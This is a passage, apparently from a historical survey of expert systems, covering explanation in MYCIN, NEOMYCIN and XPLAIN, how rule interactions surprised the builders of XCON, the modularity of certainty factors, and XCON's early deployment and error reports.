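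Reorganizing the rules took many hours with their original authors, who had to help work out what the conditions were for. Clancey also warned that experts would now have to classify their knowledge as well as state it. Some of the strategy remained hidden. NEOMYCIN compared alternatives at one level before moving to more specific ones, but this preference was only implicit in the order of its meta-rules. The order of some other meta-rules was arbitrary, because Clancey had no theory for ranking them. NEOMYCIN also had no support knowledge, so it still could not have explained the tetracycline rule.

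In 1993 Clancey described another drawback of making a program's reasons more explicit, which is that the program can become less robust. One of NEOMYCIN's meta-rules was to generalize questions by asking a broad question before a narrow one. Suppose a builder adds the reasons for doing so, for example that the physician is in a hurry and the specific finding is rare. The program then has to check whether both are true, and it will no longer generalize in other situations where that might have helped.

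### Recording reasons as the program is written

The Digitalis Advisor's programmers had used reasons to write it that the program did not contain. Swartout's solution was XPLAIN, a system that generated the program automatically and recorded why it wrote each part. He used it to recreate major portions of the Digitalis Advisor.

XPLAIN needed two bodies of knowledge. The *domain model* contained medical facts. For example, low potassium, high calcium and extra digitalis each make other parts of the heart more likely to take over from its natural pacemaker, which can lead to a dangerous rhythm called ventricular fibrillation. The *domain principles* were general methods. One principle was that if a finding adds to a drug's dangerous effect, the program should check for it and reduce the dose if it is present.

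The part of XPLAIN that wrote the code started with the goal of administering digitalis and broke it into smaller goals, one of which was to anticipate toxicity. For this goal it selected the principle about dangerous effects, then searched the domain model for matching findings, which were low potassium and high calcium. It generated a specific step for each, such as reducing the dose if potassium is low. It kept breaking goals down until it reached basic operations like addition, and it saved the whole tree of goals along with the facts it had matched.

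When a user asks why the program requests the patient's potassium level, XPLAIN finds that step in the tree. It replies that the program uses the level to anticipate toxicity and explains how low potassium and digitalis can both lead to ventricular fibrillation. If the user then asks why the program requests the calcium level, XPLAIN gives a shorter answer that points out the similarity to potassium.

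The simplest alternative is to attach a written explanation to each piece of code, but a programmer can later change the code and forget to update the text. XPLAIN instead derives its justifications from the same facts that produced the code. These justifications also help a little with prediction. A reader who knows the principle about dangerous effects can tell that the program will check for every finding in the domain model that fits the principle, and that XPLAIN will generate another check if somebody adds another such finding. The reader may still not know what dose the program will recommend for a patient with several of these findings at once.

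The drawback of XPLAIN's approach is that a system's builders must state both the facts and the methods of their field precisely enough for a machine to write a program from them. Swartout also set aside several difficult problems in automatic programming, including how to choose between different ways of writing the same step and how to recover from a dead end. XPLAIN asked the developer for any numerical weights the program needed, so a user might learn why the program reduced a dose but not why it chose that amount. XPLAIN also could not clear up confusion about what a question meant. If a fact in the domain model was wrong, XPLAIN could produce a faulty step and a convincing reason for it.

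### Explanations from causal models

Wallis and Shortliffe built a small prototype that used one network of causes and effects for both reasoning and explanation. They rated each concept for complexity and importance, and users rated their own expertise from 1 to 10. By default, an explanation included concepts whose complexity was between the user's level and two points above it. It also included any concept whose importance was at least two points above the user's level.

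In one example, the user asks how overactive parathyroid glands cause kidney stones. At level 3, the explanation is that the glands raise blood calcium, which causes the stones. If the user asks for more detail, the program adds that the extra calcium comes from the breakdown of bone and reaches the urine. A user at level 7 who asks about the bone breakdown learns which cells are responsible and what activates them.

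The builders had to set all the ratings by hand, and where they did not want to break a causal link into smaller steps, they stored a written explanation instead. Knowing the causes was also not enough to make a diagnosis. A disease may almost always produce a certain sign, but the same sign can have other causes. To reason from the sign back to the disease, a program needs to know how common each cause is, and such figures are rarely available in medicine. Wallis and Shortliffe thought it more realistic to ask an expert for an estimate, but the program cannot explain that number either.

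Clancey tried something similar with MYCIN's 40 rules for diagnosing bacterial meningitis. He wrote a program that related each rule to the usual course of an infection, in which an organism enters the body, travels to the site, multiplies and causes symptoms. For the alcoholic rule, the program explained that alcoholics have weak defenses and may inhale secretions from the mouth and throat, which lets organisms into the lungs. It left out the age condition because it had information about which conditions were only for screening.

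He did not recommend rewriting the rules to follow this sequence, because physicians often cannot confirm the intermediate steps and tend to infer from the diagnosis how an organism entered the body. The causal account gives a reason to believe the rule, but MYCIN did not reason that way, so a student who understood the account perfectly would still not know which question MYCIN would ask next.

### The case for the trace

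Davis chose to make MYCIN's explanations accurate even at the expense of making them easy to understand. In *Explanation*, he describes the temptation to "dress things up just a bit" where the program's behavior was unimpressive or hard to follow. He resisted because the explanations were also used for debugging, and a flattering account would have hidden the faults. Swartout wanted explanations to provide more than a trace of the program's steps, but he agreed that those taken directly from a program's code are sure to be consistent with it.

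An explanation can satisfy people without being true. Clancey notes that medical students have long learned to think of bacteria as eating glucose, which helps them remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid is a sign of bacterial meningitis. Biological research has discredited this explanation, though it still works as a memory aid. MYCIN's trace contained no such account, but the engine had used every rule the trace cited. Many later methods, such as fitting a simpler model to a complicated one or asking a language model to explain its own answer, cannot guarantee that the explanation matches the computation.

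The record was not complete, however. Davis warned that the first eight or nine questions of a consultation came from a start-up phase with special mechanisms, and that a user who asked about those questions could run into "some perplexing operations". He also acknowledged that even a full record may explain very little. For example, if a program works out the properties of an electrical network, repeating its arithmetic will not teach anyone much physics.

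Clancey did not fault MYCIN's builders for using rules. The uniform format had let them build and test the program quickly when little was known about expert systems, and writing the knowledge down let other people examine it. His own criticisms depended on being able to read the rules. According to Tong, most commercial shells could explain the rules themselves only by displaying text that somebody had written for each one, which was the method Swartout had warned about.

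By 1993 Clancey no longer believed that each rule had one objective justification, and he thought it more useful to record what had been wrong with earlier versions of a rule and how people had used them. He also wished that he had taken MYCIN to the medical school before building GUIDON. He would have shown students what it could do, then challenged them to find new cases in the clinic on which it would fail, and to explain why. To do well, a student would have had to predict what the program would do with a new patient, which is not necessary for following a trace or accepting a justification.

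## How can a program that follows written rules surprise its authors?

People often say that a computer does only what its programmers tell it to do. Ada Lovelace made a similar point in 1843 about the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical computer. She wrote that it "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do whatever people knew how to order it to do. If this is also true of an expert system, the people who wrote its rules might seem to have nothing left to learn about its behavior.

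### From Lovelace to Samuel

In an essay on whether machines can think, Turing (1950) considered a stronger version of Lovelace's objection, that a machine can never take people by surprise. He replied that machines surprised him "with great frequency", largely because he calculated too little or too carelessly beforehand. For example, he might assume that the voltage was the same at two points, forget the assumption, and then be surprised by the result of the experiment. He thought the objection rested on a fallacy to which philosophers and mathematicians are especially prone, the belief that a person who learns a fact immediately sees all its consequences.

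He expected critics to answer that the machine deserves no credit for such surprises. Credit doesn't matter to people writing a rule base, who need to know whether they can foresee what the program will do.

Turing described a small program he had set up on the Manchester computer. Given one sixteen-digit number, it returned another within two seconds. He defied anyone to predict the output for a new number by studying earlier ones. Somebody who had the program itself could have worked out any output by following the instructions. The people who write a rule base can likewise read every rule, but they still have to work out the results.

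Ten years later, Wiener (1960) took up the dispute in the journal *Science*. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, he rejected the popular belief that a machine can produce only what someone has put into it. He conceded that people may eventually be able to understand any machine they build, but warned that the machine might finish its work long before they understood it. He pointed to checkers programs that reviewed past games and adjusted their own strategy. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, these programs could beat their programmers.

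Arthur Samuel, who had written IBM's checkers program, replied four months later. In the extract in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*, he insists that a machine "is not a genie, it does not work by magic". He says that, apart from occasional malfunctions, a machine puts out only what people have put in. Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's own, or follow from them by rules that the programmer specified. Burck (1964) made much the same point in *Will the Computer Outwit Man*, telling the readers of *Fortune* that a computer's conclusions "are the logical consequences of the data and program fed into it".

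The saying is true in the sense that every step follows from the data and from an instruction somebody wrote. But the authors may still not know what the program will do, just as a student can learn the few axioms of geometry in an afternoon without knowing the theorems that follow from them. Samuel was defending the claim that every step follows from the instructions, while Wiener was mainly attacking the idea that the authors therefore know what the program will do, so both could be largely right.

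MYCIN and XCON did not learn from experience, so Wiener's checkers example does not apply to them. People wrote all their rules, and the rules stayed the same throughout a run. If such a program surprises its authors, either some rule is wrong or missing, or the rules combine in a way nobody foresaw. An expert can often spot a wrong rule by reading it, but the combined effect of several sensible rules is harder to see.

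### Adding two numbers with five rules

Davis and King trace the difficulty to working memory, the only channel between rules. It is also the program's only record of its progress, whereas an ordinary program separately records which instruction comes next. In a pure rule-based system, the principle is that "any rule can fire at any time", meaning that any rule might be the next to apply. Anyone who writes a rule that adds a fact therefore has to consider how that fact might affect every other rule.

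Their example is Waterman's program, which adds two one-digit numbers by counting. To add 4 and 2, it starts from 2 and counts up four times. The table shows a conventional procedure for this next to Waterman's five rules, translated into English.

| Ordinary procedure | Waterman's rules |
|---|---|
| Set the count to 0. | Rule 1: If the program is ready and there is a list of digits, set the count to the first digit on the list and wait for the two numbers. |
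| Set the total to the second number. | Rule 2: If there is a second number but no total yet, set the total to the second number. |
| If the count equals the first number, give the total as the answer and stop. | Rule 3: If the count equals the first number, give the total as the answer, save the sum as a new rule, and stop. |
| Add 1 to the count and 1 to the total. | Rule 4: If there is a count and a total, mark both for an increase. |
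| (The programming language already has a way to add 1.) | Rule 5: If the list starts with two digits, create a rule that the second comes after the first, and remove the first from the list. |
| Go back to the test. | (The engine's cycle does this.) |

Waterman's engine works down the list, applies each rule that matches as it reaches it, and then starts again at the top. Rule 1 sets the count to 0, Rule 2 sets the total to 2, and Rule 4 marks both for an increase. No rule yet gives the digit after 0, so Rule 5 creates Rule 6, which raises the count to 1 on the next pass. The total can't become 3 until Rule 5 has created a rule for the digit after 1 and another for the digit after 2. By the time the program gives the answer 6, its rule base has grown from five rules to twelve. If asked for the same sum again, the program uses the newest rule to give the answer in one step.

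In the procedure, the line that sets the total runs only once because of its position. Rule 2's position does not ensure this, so the rule needs the condition that there is no total yet. The order of some rules still matters, although the rules do not state it. Davis and King note that if Rule 5 came before Rule 1, the program would not add at all, because Rule 1 takes its starting zero from the front of the list of digits and Rule 5 removes digits from the front of the same list. Neither rule refers to the other. Davis and King also cite Newell's family of psychological models of a memory experiment, some of which differ only in the order of two rules yet behave very differently.

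The comparison is somewhat unfair to the rules. The procedure relies on a ready-made way to add 1, while Waterman's program has to build its own and also stores its results. Davis and King acknowledge that the rule set would be smaller without these extras. They also think rules are much better suited to problems with many separate situations, such as clinical medicine, than to loops. So the example shows that it can be hard to see what five readable rules do together, but it is weak evidence about how serious the problem is in a program like MYCIN.

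Davis and King use the term *visibility of behavior flow* for how easily a person can understand a system's overall behavior, whether by watching it run or by reading its rules. They rate it poor in rule-based systems, partly because of how much a reader must keep in mind. In sample runs of XCON, working memory held about 500 facts on average. A reader can find the knowledge in a program's rules more easily than work out how the program operates. With ordinary code, a reader can usually follow the behavior but may struggle to find the knowledge it contains.

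Moran wrote a rule-based model of how people picture a map, using tags in working memory to pass signals between rules. He called the program very delicate because "one little slip with a tag and it goes off the track".

### A general rule and its exceptions

McDermott wrote XCON in OPS4, a language for rule-based programs. On almost every cycle, several of XCON's rules match, often in more than one way. The choice frequently makes no difference, as when XCON could fill either of two parts of a cabinet first. When it matters, XCON relies on OPS4's *special-case strategy*. If the facts that match one rule include all the facts that match another, plus at least one more, OPS4 applies the first rule, on the assumption that its author meant it for this particular situation.

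Two of XCON's rules for installing power supplies illustrate the strategy. They are ASSIGN-POWER-SUPPLY-2 and ASSIGN-POWER-SUPPLY-7, or Supply-2 and Supply-7 for short.

- Supply-2: If the current context is assigning a power supply, a module of any type is in a cabinet at a known position, the cabinet has space for that module's power supply, and a power supply is available, then put the power supply in the space.
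- Supply-7: If the current context is assigning a power supply, a *unibus adaptor* is in a cabinet at a known position, the cabinet has space for its power supply, a power supply is available, and an *H7101 regulator* is available, then put the power supply and the regulator in the space.

A unibus adaptor is a type of module that connects the computer to a channel for peripheral devices. When XCON has just placed one, and a power supply and a regulator are both available, the rules Supply-2 and Supply-7 both match. In McDermott's code, Supply-2 matches six facts and Supply-7 matches the same six plus the regulator, so the engine applies Supply-7. That rule marks the power supply as installed and the space as filled, so Supply-2 no longer matches for this module.

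Neither rule refers to the other, and Supply-2 contains no exception for unibus adaptors. Read literally, Supply-2 has XCON install a power supply on its own for any type of module. To find out when XCON will do that, a reader needs to know every rule that is a special case of Supply-2.

If somebody deletes Supply-7, Supply-2 still matches, and it installs the power supply without the regulator because no more specific rule takes precedence. XCON now uses Supply-2 in a new situation, although nobody has edited that rule. McDermott prints four of the nine rules in this context. The two besides Supply-2 and Supply-7 would not correct the omission, because each applies only when a part is unavailable. XCON would still produce its diagrams, and the only sign of trouble might be the regulator's name in its list of unused parts.

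Each context in XCON also had a rule whose only condition was that the context was the current one, and whose action was to leave it. Because this was the most general rule in its context, the engine's special-case strategy held it back until no other rule matched. The rule therefore meant "leave when there is nothing left to do", but the engine supplied that condition, so someone reading the rule alone would expect XCON to abandon every subtask as soon as it began.

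The strategy suited the way Digital's experts talked. McDermott found that their descriptions tended to take the form "do this, unless that". The usual action became one rule, and each exception became another. The experts were poor at listing exceptions in advance, so the early XCON made mistakes that astonished them, though the missing condition usually seemed obvious once they saw the output. McDermott could sometimes correct a mistake just by copying the rule that caused it and adding a condition to the copy. More often, he also had to add rules to gather the information XCON needed to recognize the exception. He found both kinds of repair straightforward, but a rule's exceptions accumulated in other rules, where somebody reading the original would not see them.

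Other engines use different priorities. In OPS-5, a later language of the same family, the engine first favors rules that match the newest facts, then more specific rules, according to UT Austin's *Conflict Resolution*. To predict which rule it will select, a reader also needs to know the order in which the facts arrived. Davis and King thought methods based on recency made it easy to add a rule but somewhat harder to predict and control when the engine would select it.

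### Counting the possible interactions

Ideally, someone who adds a rule would check it against every existing rule. A rule base with *n* rules has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. XCON had 772 rules in 1980, including 292 for general jobs such as counting components and printing results, which makes 297,606 pairs. It later reached 6,200 rules, which makes 19,216,900 pairs. The number of rules grew about eightfold and the number of pairs about 65-fold. These figures are upper limits on the number of pairs that interact, since most pairs of rules never affect each other, but they don't count effects that take three or more rules to produce.

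XCON's contexts kept most pairs of rules from competing directly. Every rule checked that its context was active and that no other context had become active more recently. Apart from the 106 rules that printed the output, XCON had 666 rules in 84 contexts, or about eight per context. Eight rules make 28 pairs, so 84 contexts of that size contain 2,352 pairs, about 1 percent of the 221,445 pairs that 666 rules could form.

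McDermott wrote that changes to XCON rarely had bad side effects, and that when they did, the effects usually stayed within the changed rule's context. He gave no counts, and he was describing a rule base he had built and knew well. Still, his account is a reason to think that contexts made XCON much more manageable than the number of rule pairs suggests.

Contexts limit which rules can apply next, but a new fact can stay in working memory long after its context has ended, and other rules can respond to it then. McDermott reported that the facts one rule adds ordinarily match part of the conditions of many others, "in many different contexts". To work out exactly which rules could follow which, he would have had to trace every possible order. He considered that more or less impossible, so he took measurements from sample orders instead.

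An engineer who changed one of XCON's rules to use a longer cable could also change which other parts the customer has to buy. The rule applies when a cable has to run from the last box of parts in one cabinet to the first box in the next. It replaces the existing cable with a ten-foot one and adds ten feet to the recorded length of the unibus, the channel for peripheral devices. Rules in another context check that length and add a repeater if it exceeds a limit. The repeater takes up space in a box. If the remaining parts no longer fit, XCON can try them in a different sequence, and if that fails, it adds another box to the order, which may need another cabinet.

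McDermott ordered the subtasks so that each decision would affect only parts of the configuration that XCON had not yet settled, so the program seldom had to undo anything. But an early decision could still influence everything that came after it. XCON also had only a name for each context, with no description of its purpose. Digital's engineers later tried to make such structure explicit with a method called RIME.

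### When the rules are uncertain

MYCIN usually applied every rule relevant to its goal and combined their certainty factors, so a specific rule did not displace a general one as it did in XCON. This created a different problem, because adding or deleting one rule could make another rule's certainty factor wrong.

*The Myth of Modularity in Rule-Based Systems* (Heckerman and Horvitz, 2013), a 1986 workshop paper that went online much later, distinguishes two properties that people had conflated. A rule base has *syntactic modularity* if people can add or delete a rule without editing the others, and *semantic modularity* if doing so does not affect whether the others are valid. Rules have syntactic modularity by design. Rules that hold with certainty also have semantic modularity, apart from outright contradictions. For example, if two lines are parallel, they do not intersect, and no further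 rule can change that. Rules that are uncertain seldom have semantic modularity.

Suppose somebody has one of two urns, each equally likely. Urn 1 contains one white ball and two black ones, and Urn 2 contains two white balls and one black one. The person draws balls without looking inside and does not put them back. A sensible rule would be that a black ball is evidence for Urn 1, but the right certainty factor for it is not obvious.

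If the first ball is black, the probability of Urn 1 rises from 1/2 to 2/3. If the second ball is also black, the urn must be Urn 1, since Urn 2 had only one black ball. If the first ball is white, the probability of Urn 1 falls to 1/3, and a black ball on the second draw brings it back to 1/2.

Heckerman and Horvitz convert such changes into certainty factors. Let *H* be the hypothesis, *E* the new evidence and *e* whatever is already known. They start from the likelihood ratio

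λ = p(*E* | *H* and *e*) / p(*E* | not *H* and *e*),

which compares how probable the new evidence is if the hypothesis is true with how probable it is if the hypothesis is false. One certainty factor consistent with MYCIN's arithmetic is (λ − 1)/λ when λ is at least 1, and λ − 1 when it is smaller. After a white ball, a black one is certain to come from Urn 1 and has a probability of 1/2 from Urn 2. So λ is 2 and the certainty factor is 0.5. After a black ball, another black one has a probability of 1/2 from Urn 1 and 0 from Urn 2, so λ is infinite and the certainty factor is 1. MYCIN's format allows only one number per rule, so whichever number the rule's author chose would be wrong in one of these two cases.

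Semantic modularity requires the certainty factor to be the same whatever *e* is. In a situation like this, it is the same only if the pieces of evidence are independent of one another both when the hypothesis is true and when it is false. The urns meet this condition if the person puts each ball back before drawing again, and the certainty factor for a black ball is then always 0.5.

Adding a third hypothesis can break the rule again, and MYCIN usually had more than two organisms to choose between. Suppose there are three equally likely urns, one half white and half black, one all white and one all black, and a person draws from one of them, putting each ball back. A black ball on the first draw is no evidence for the mixed urn, because black is just as likely if the urn is one of the other two, so the certainty factor is 0. But if a white ball has already come out, the urn cannot be all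 black, so a black ball proves that it is the mixed one and the certainty factor is 1.

Trouble also arises when one piece of evidence bears on several hypotheses. Heckerman and Horvitz borrow a story in which a neighbor phones Mr. Holmes to say that his burglar alarm is ringing. On the way home, he hears on the radio about an earthquake, which could also have set off the alarm. The news weakens the alarm as evidence of a burglary, so a rule that infers burglary from an alarm cannot have one fixed weight. MYCIN's rule about a low white cell count has the same form, since it takes one finding as evidence for three bacteria.

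MYCIN's builders had admitted that many of their rules were not independent in this way. *Modular Belief Updates and Confusion about Measures of Certainty in Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz and Heckerman, 2014), also written in the 1980s, found the same unstated assumption in INTERNIST-1, a second medical program. These arguments show that fixed certainty factors cannot be exactly right in most realistic cases, but not how much worse MYCIN's advice was as a result. That would depend on how large the errors were and whether they changed the choice of drug.

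Heckerman and Horvitz propose a different format, the *influence diagram*, a graph in which arrows show which facts directly affect the probabilities of others. Suppose Mr. Holmes remembers that it is April 1 and wonders whether the phone call was a prank. He adds an arrow from the date to the phone call and has to revise only the probabilities for the call. People still have to reconsider some probabilities after a change, but they can see from the arrows which ones. However, the number of probabilities needed for one item generally grows exponentially with the number of arrows leading into it.

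XCON's rules were not semantically modular, even though they had no certainty factors. Unlike the rule about parallel lines, which states a truth, Supply-2 prescribes an action. That action suits the modules it is applied to only as long as Supply-7 takes precedence for unibus adaptors.

### Don't all large programs have interactions?

Ordinary programs can surprise their authors in the same way, because their procedures also share data, and a change in one can disturb another thousands of lines away. Turing's explanation of why machines surprised him applies to any program whose consequences take work to derive. Davis and King compare rules with procedures through one small example, which doesn't show whether large rule-based programs have more interactions than large procedural ones.

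Rules do make the interactions harder to find. In ordinary code, a reader can search for a procedure's name to see where it is called. To discover that Supply-7 overrides Supply-2, the reader has to compare the two rules' conditions and know how the system resolves conflicts, because no such search would reveal it. Any rule might run next in a pure rule-based system, whereas Davis and King point out that an ordinary program does not normally let its data select from among all its procedures.

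Builders can recover some of this explicitness by having a rule add a symbol to working memory that only one other rule recognizes, which amounts to calling that rule by name. Davis and King regard frequent use of this trick as a sign that the problem does not suit rules, or that the builder has divided it up badly. They are more comfortable with symbols that mark a recognizable state and make a whole group of rules eligible, as most of XCON's contexts do. Using contexts sacrifices some of the freedom for any rule to apply at any time, but it leaves a reader with far fewer rules to consider at each step.

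Rule-based programs also tend to break in a less obvious way. Removing a procedure from an ordinary program will usually cripple it, and its authors will notice. Davis and King expected many rule-based programs to keep behaving reasonably as someone removed one rule after another, because each remaining rule still checks whether it is relevant. They counted this as a strength, and it is one while a program is still growing. But it also makes a missing rule harder to notice, since XCON without Supply-7 would still configure the rest of the order.

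## What did XCON's first two years show?

In April 1980, when XCON had 772 rules and had been in regular use for about three months, McDermott concluded from building it that a program can do expert work by recognizing at each step what to do next, with very little trial and error. He also concluded that with rules "the job of refining and extending the system's knowledge is quite easy". When he wrote this, he had made nearly all the changes to the rules himself. Over the rest of the year, many more people began to use XCON, and Digital's own staff learned to change it.

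### Why the rules seemed easy to change

McDermott's evidence came mainly from four months in 1979, when he showed XCON's mistakes to Digital's experts and corrected them. The context in which XCON had gone wrong was usually obvious, so he could quickly find the faulty rule and add a more specific copy of it.

He thought bad side effects were rare because most of XCON's rules responded to the presence of something. A rule that requires the absence of something is more fragile, because another rule can switch it off by adding a fact. XCON had some of these too, including one that assigned a disk drive with a single connection only if no drives with two connections were still waiting.

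The task also made XCON easier to change. XCON seldom had to undo a step, so someone writing a new rule could concentrate on describing the situation in which it should apply. The problem was also a manageable size. In his 1981 article, McDermott recalls that the project almost began with the PDP-11, another Digital computer family, which had more than ten times as many components and vaguer constraints on combining them. He thought that if it had, Digital would probably never have adopted XCON. XCON was therefore easy to change partly because it began with the VAX-11/780, and other rule-based systems may not be as easy to change.

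Digital's experts could not check McDermott's repairs to XCON by reading the rules. An OPS4 rule looks "only remotely like its English equivalent", and McDermott conceded that anyone not fluent in the language needed a human translator. MYCIN, by contrast, could print its own rules in English. Digital's experts judged XCON by its output and relied on McDermott to turn their criticisms into rules.

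### What XCON did on 20 orders

McDermott recorded which rules XCON applied on 20 sample orders. An average order had 88 components and took 1,056 rule applications, about 200 of which only printed the results.

The size of an order was a poor guide to how many rules XCON would apply. One order with 102 components took 1,083 rule applications, while another with 99 took 1,900. The second was one of two orders for which XCON had to try three arrangements of the modules on the unibus before it found an acceptable one. Each failed arrangement took an average of 281 rule applications.

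On an average order, XCON used about 290 of its 666 rules, or 44 percent, not counting the 106 rules that print results. The other percentages here also leave out those 106 rules. Longer runs mostly repeated the same rules. XCON applied each rule it used about twice in the shortest runs and about five times in the longest.

About 31 percent of the rules applied on all 20 orders, and McDermott called these the core knowledge of the field. Another 32 percent, or about 212 rules, never applied. The rest were spread fairly evenly between these extremes. He suspected that a sample of 200 orders would leave very few rules unused, but that the rules outside the core would still be spread evenly from common to rare.

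So many rarely used rules make it hard to know when a sample is large enough. About 36 rules each applied to exactly one of the 20 orders, an average of 1.8 per order. If the sample was typical, the next order would probably have used a rule or two that none of the first 20 had.

He also counted how many different rules came immediately after each rule, a number he called its fan-out. The average fan-out grew as he included more orders.

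| Orders taken together | Average number of different successors | Largest number for any rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (five separate runs) | 1.21 to 1.42 | 4 to 9 |
| 5 | 1.67 | 12 |
| 10 | 1.86 | 12 |
| 20 | 1.98 | 12 |

About three quarters of the rules had only one successor on a single order, but only about half did over all 20 orders. Because the average number of successors was still rising, McDermott treated 2 as a lower limit. He used 8 as the upper limit because only rules from the current context, or from a context that a rule has just opened, can apply next.

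An exact figure was "more or less impossible" to obtain, because he would have had to trace the effects of every possible order. XCON's database described about 240 basic components, plus 180 bundles of them. Even if customers could order no more than one of each basic component, there would be 2²⁴⁰ combinations, or about 10⁷², although most would not make a working computer.

McDermott assumed an average of 3 successors to show how large the network of rules might be. In a conference paper that describes the program as of June 1980, he gives 3 as the average without mentioning that it is an assumption. His 1981 article likewise refers to three possible paths at each of about 1,000 steps. The measurements support only a figure between 2 and 8.

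On any one order, the facts in working memory determined which rule XCON applied next. A person reading the rules could often narrow the next one down to a handful, but would need to know those facts to identify it. A trace did not make the process much easier to follow. The one McDermott printed for a large order runs to about 140 lines, even though it lists only the contexts XCON entered and omits the individual rules.

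### The test of late 1979

After the first demonstration in April 1979, McDermott guessed from XCON's mistakes that it had about half the knowledge it needed. He suggested that an adequate version might take four or five months, and the suggestion "somehow became a commitment" to deliver a program by the end of September. It had to configure at least 75 percent of orders correctly and be easy to modify to handle the rest. He finished a day and a half early. By then the rule base had tripled, so the prototype had contained only about a third of the rules. Special situations had needed twice as many as the basic task.

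In October and November, Digital tested XCON on its 50 most recently booked orders. Six experts checked the results, ten orders at a time. They spent eight hours on the first order, two on the second and about one on each of the others.

XCON's output contained a great deal to check. A sample printout from December 1979 gives the position of every part in a system with 142 components. The order included ten disk drives of one type but a controller for only eight, so XCON left two drives out and printed a note that the customer might have forgotten a second controller. The same printout assigns a three-foot cable to a connection that XCON estimated at 25.3 feet. McDermott acknowledged that XCON could not yet work out some cable lengths properly, because it had no information about the customer's room and laid the devices out in a line.

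The experts found 12 mistakes in XCON's configuration knowledge. After each group of ten orders, McDermott corrected the rules, and XCON reran the orders it had got wrong along with the next group. By the end, it had configured all 50 orders correctly. According to McDermott, all but two of the mistakes concerned finer details than Digital's human configurers worked out. The experts thought XCON would probably do a better job than people, whose attention lapses, and Digital decided to put it into regular use.

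If each of the 12 mistakes affected a different order, XCON configured 38 of the 50 correctly at the first attempt, or 76 percent, just above what McDermott had promised. The perfect score at the end is weaker evidence, because he had corrected the program using those same orders. The test was also small for a task with so many exceptions. A situation that arises in one order in a hundred has about a 60 percent chance of not appearing in 50.

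### Problem reports on 40 percent of orders

XCON's early results in regular use were very good. McDermott reported in April 1980 that experts had examined its output for more than 300 further orders and found only nine configurations unacceptable, or about 3 percent. He had easily fixed the rules responsible.

Later that year Digital introduced a form for reporting problems. From May to December 1980, the plants that assembled and tested the computers sent in forms for about 40 percent of the orders XCON processed. McDermott writes that this disturbed many people, who had expected XCON to configure at least 90 percent of orders correctly before long.

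The 40 percent is not an error rate, because the plants filled in a form whenever their staff believed that a configuration was wrong. Vaidis Mongirdas, a Digital engineer, then looked for the cause. The problems fell fairly evenly into five classes:

- an incorrect description of a component in the database
- incorrect configuration knowledge
- missing configuration knowledge
- an error in the data that someone had given XCON
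- a misunderstanding by the person who reported the problem, when XCON had made no mistake

Only the second and third classes concern the rules. If the classes were equal in size, each would account for about 8 percent of orders, so wrong or missing rules would account for about 16 percent. Adding the incorrect component descriptions brings the total to about 24 percent. XCON may therefore have configured around three quarters of its orders correctly, which is close to its score on the first attempt in the 1979 test. These rough estimates leave out any errors that nobody at the plants noticed.

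Even 16 percent is about five times the rate of unacceptable configurations in the earlier report. McDermott attributes the poor results to XCON's inexperience, since it had processed "only a tiny fraction of the set of possible orders". His measurements on the 20 orders make this plausible, but several other things changed in the same period. The average order became much more complex. XCON spread to all of Digital's assembly plants in the United States, and in October it began to configure a second computer, the VAX-11/750. McDermott's group had also just rewritten the program, which may have introduced new errors. The way errors were counted changed too, since the experts had decided whether a configuration was acceptable, while the plants reported anything they thought was wrong. The published numbers do not show how much each of these contributed.

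McDermott valued the reports as a way to test XCON continuously. They led to about 100 new rules by the end of the year.

### Growth, a rewrite and more growth

XCON's rule base did not grow steadily. McDermott gives these approximate sizes:

| Date | Rules | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | 250 | first prototype |
| September 1979 | 750 | corrections and additions from Digital's experts |
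| June 1980 | 500 | rewrite in a new language |
| December 1980 | 850 | new abilities and missing knowledge |

The rewrite was prompted by OPS5, a new version of the language that made rules easier to write and read. Translating the existing rules would have taken a few weeks. McDermott and three colleagues at Carnegie Mellon instead spent about four person-months rebuilding the program, because it now contained a great deal of knowledge that its design had not allowed for. In some places it had many rules where one general rule would do. McDermott had also written two subtasks as ordinary LISP routines instead of rules, because the experts had sworn that he had all the relevant knowledge about them, but the experts turned out to be wrong.

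The group eliminated about 300 rules and added about 50. About 100 of the eliminated rules had only tested whether a subtask was complete, and OPS5's new way of describing components made another 50 unnecessary. The group eliminated the remaining 150, a fifth of the old rule base, by removing redundancy, finding generalizations and simplifying the program's strategies. Those 150 rules had been there only because of the way the rule base had grown.

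McDermott was surprised by how long the rewrite took and how much smaller the result was. He still thought a program like XCON has to grow piece by piece, since experts reveal what they know only when they see it make mistakes. But he now warned that such growth is likely to leave a rule base "convoluted" and harder for its maintainers to follow, and he expected XCON to need rewriting again. This qualifies his claim of the year before, because a change that is easy to make can still leave the whole rule base a little harder to understand.

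The program grew again at once. In July 1980 a plant manager complained that XCON completed every incomplete order by adding the missing parts. This shocked McDermott, because Digital had wanted the program largely for that purpose. But plants assembled what they could of an incomplete order and asked the customer about the rest, so a diagram that included the missing parts was no use for assembly. About a fifth of orders were incomplete. XCON was therefore changed to configure these orders twice, the second time without the components that depended on missing parts. The change required about 50 new rules and less than a person-month of work.

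The plant then asked for a way to handle customers who ordered many nearly identical computers and wanted them configured for a particular use. This took about 100 rules. Each one applies when a customer's special requirement matters, and changes the facts in working memory so that the ordinary rules will produce a configuration that satisfies it. Another 100 rules enabled XCON to lay out the equipment in a customer's room.

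McDermott cites the first two additions as support for the claim that rule-based programs can grow incrementally. Nobody had planned for either, and both required virtually no change to the existing rules, so they are good evidence that XCON was easy to extend. The rules for special customers also show why such an extension can make a program harder to predict. They change the facts that the older rules respond to, so an older rule may now lead to a different configuration even though nobody has edited it.

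### Handing XCON over to Digital

Until the end of 1980, Carnegie Mellon did almost all the development work. Digital planned a group of 12 people to take over, five of whom would maintain and extend the rules. Some of the five had almost no programming experience. According to McDermott, they became proficient in OPS5 in about three months on average, and could then make suitable changes when a problem came up. Two members of the group extended XCON to the VAX-11/750 in October, and Digital took over all further work in January 1981.

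Polit, who worked at Digital, describes a harder transfer. Digital had not chosen the maintenance group for its knowledge of AI, and nobody in it knew the language XCON was written in. The group needed about a year and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon to take over maintenance of the program, which by then had about 1,000 rules. Polit says Digital "learned the hard way" that an expert system needs specially trained people to maintain it. The company later set up a training program to avoid the same trouble with other systems. Students took a fourteen-week AI course, then spent nine months as apprentices building expert systems.

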